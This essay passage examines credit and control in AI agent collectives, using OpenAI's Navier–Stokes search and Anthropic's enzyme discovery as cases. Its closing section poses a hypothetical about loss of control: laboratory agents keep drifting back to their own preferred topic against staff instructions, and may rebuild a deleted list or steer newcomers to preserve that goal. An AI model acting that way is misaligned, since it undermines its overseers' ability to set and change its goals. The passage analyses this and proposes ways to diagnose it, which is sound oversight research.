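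According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), staff heard rumours on 1 September that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and set a new internal model to work on all the open ones. For Navier–Stokes, they asked some groups of agents to prove that a fluid's motion always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down. Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe frictionless fluids, in about 50 hours. Staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and told them about the Euler result. After 88 hours, a group of about 10,000 agents had proved that a smooth outside force can drive a fluid at rest to unlimited speed. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the work cost "millions of dollars".

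OpenAI's staff had built both Kitcher's division of labour and Zollman's limited communication into the search. Agents could exchange messages within their own group, and staff encouraged different groups to try different approaches. Staff waited some time before using Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the best ideas and pass them between groups. This arrangement may have kept a single failure from discouraging all the agents at once. OpenAI describes no comparable run with free communication, so the size of any benefit is unknown.

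The mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already developed the idea of breaking such equations with an outside force, a term that most experts leave out, according to Scientific American. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic took up their approach, with help from language models, about a year before OpenAI's announcement. On 15 August they proved that the Euler equations break down under a smooth force.

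Buckmaster finds OpenAI's timing and approach troubling. Buckmaster knew of hardly anyone else trying to reach Navier–Stokes through a smooth external force, OpenAI began after news of the pair's progress had spread, and the two had been putting their drafts into Codex. Buckmaster also says that this doesn't establish that OpenAI used their data, and accuses nobody of doing so.

OpenAI replies that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before its release. It thinks anonymised data from the pair's use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but cannot rule this out. It acknowledges that the pair were first to solve the Euler problem with an outside force, and points out that its own agents solved the version without one.

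The differences between the proofs are good evidence that nobody copied a proof, but weaker evidence that nobody passed on a hint, since a hint about which route to try could lead to a different proof. OpenAI's practice of giving every version of the problem to some group could explain the route without any hint or copying. OpenAI offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge its prompts, which could help confirm this.

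### Where the discoverer ends

Both sides agree on enough to show how much the boundary matters.

| The collective includes | What the added members contributed |
|---|---|
| The agents | They found and wrote the proof |
| OpenAI's staff as well | They chose the problems, moved agents and passed on ideas |
| Buckmaster and Alpöge as well | Rumours about their work prompted the effort |
| Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa as well | They opened up the study of outside forces |

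Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as both autonomous and directed by OpenAI's mathematicians, which puts the boundary at the second row. The third row is awkward because a rumour about Buckmaster and Alpöge started the search, so they helped to cause the result even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct. But starting a search is different from helping to find the proof. If a collective includes everyone whose actions affected the outcome, its boundary will nearly always be too wide for assigning credit.

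The boundary also depends on what an investigator wants to predict. Someone forecasting which problem OpenAI's system will work on next needs to know about the staff and the rumours they hear. Someone forecasting how well the system will do once it has started probably needs to know only about the agents and the staff who guide them.

Anthropic's enzyme search raises similar difficulties with a smaller team. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says that its Claude model made the find "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The staff chose to look at reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and about 950 agents then searched for 21 hours. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) describes how the agents gathered more than 200,000 of these enzymes, picked out 3,500 candidate systems and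 wrote reports on 20.

*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, describes an enzyme found in viruses that infect bacteria. The enzyme's gene sits next to a partner gene and a long row of repeated DNA, which resembles part of CRISPR, the bacterial system that biologists adapted for editing genes. According to the paper, records of the agents' work show that Claude noticed the repeats by reading the DNA directly. The standard approach sorts sequences by features that researchers choose beforehand, so it can miss unexpected ones. Researchers don't yet know what the system does for the virus.

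Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist in Copenhagen, and colleagues had studied the same enzymes as Anthropic for four years. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Mestre says that the team had been sharing its research with Claude and that Anthropic's finding matched it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) quotes Mestre as worrying that Anthropic had used this material to train later models. Recul notes that Mestre doesn't allege deliberate copying. Mestre thinks it more plausible that people and earlier knowledge guided the search more than the word "autonomous" suggests.

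Anthropic answers that it doesn't train Claude on users' transcripts, that its molecular biologists cannot see them, and that it knows of no earlier published work on the system. This is consistent with Mestre's account, since the Copenhagen team hadn't published. The technical report also suggests the work was only partly autonomous. Bot Mutiny points out that the search ran without human intervention, but in the later analysis the authors gave the directions while Claude wrote and ran the code. The claim of autonomy is therefore much stronger for noticing the pattern than for working out what it might mean.

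Measures of shared information can't settle either dispute, because they can't distinguish independent discovery from copying. Rerunning the search with a model trained before the Copenhagen team first used Claude could be more informative. If that model picked out the same repeats, the team's transcripts can't have been necessary for finding them. A failure would be harder to interpret, since an older model might be worse at spotting them.

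### How much the staff still decide

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) estimates that by mid-August, agents in the company's research organisation were running for 3.1 working days for each day a person worked. People still set the priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to scale up, pause or release a model. In the preceding six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

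An update in November measured success without any human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimates:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

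OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, which could greatly affect the success rate. Suppose agents did only these two kinds of work and never improved. If monitoring grew from 20% to 40% of their tasks, their overall success would rise from 36% to 47%. But for this to explain the whole 23-point rise in the first row, more than 40% of all tasks would have had to change from the harder kind to the easier, so it seems much more likely that the agents improved somewhat.

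These figures describe capability on tasks that somebody chose. The September report addresses goals more directly when it notes that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. That is weak evidence about who makes the decisions, because an agent could write a million words of code and then set a laboratory's direction for a year in one sentence.

### Goals given and goals acquired

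Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, distinguish the *entity* that sets a goal from the *system* it uses to achieve the goal, and allow the two to overlap to any degree. To stay in control, the entity must also be able to change the goal. In the Navier–Stokes search, OpenAI's staff were the entity, and the agents were most of the system. When staff took agents off the other Millennium problems, the agents worked on Navier–Stokes instead, much as the first furniture firm switched from chairs to tables when its owner asked. That suggests the goal was the staff's. The evidence would be stronger if the same agents had switched problems with their memories intact, since an agent that starts afresh has no old goal to give up.

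The agents had more freedom in the enzyme search, because they decided which candidates were interesting. But they were still choosing how to carry out an instruction, like an employee who is told to find a good restaurant and picks a Greek one.

A team that lasts for months could acquire a goal through what it writes down. Suppose a laboratory's agents keep a shared list of promising leads, and each new agent reads the list before choosing what to work on. Early success with viral enzymes fills the list with viruses, so later agents study viruses and add more viruses to the list. The staff then ask for work on soil bacteria, but within a week most of the agents have gone back to studying viruses.

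The staff could first give the new instruction to a single agent with no list. If it too drifts back to viruses, the preference probably comes from the model's training and belongs to each agent separately. If it doesn't, they could delete the list for everyone. If the drift then stopped, the cause was a flaw in how the laboratory kept its records. But if the agents rebuilt the list from memory, or began steering newcomers towards viruses in their messages, neither the staff's instructions nor the preferences of any one agent would explain what the laboratory was doing.
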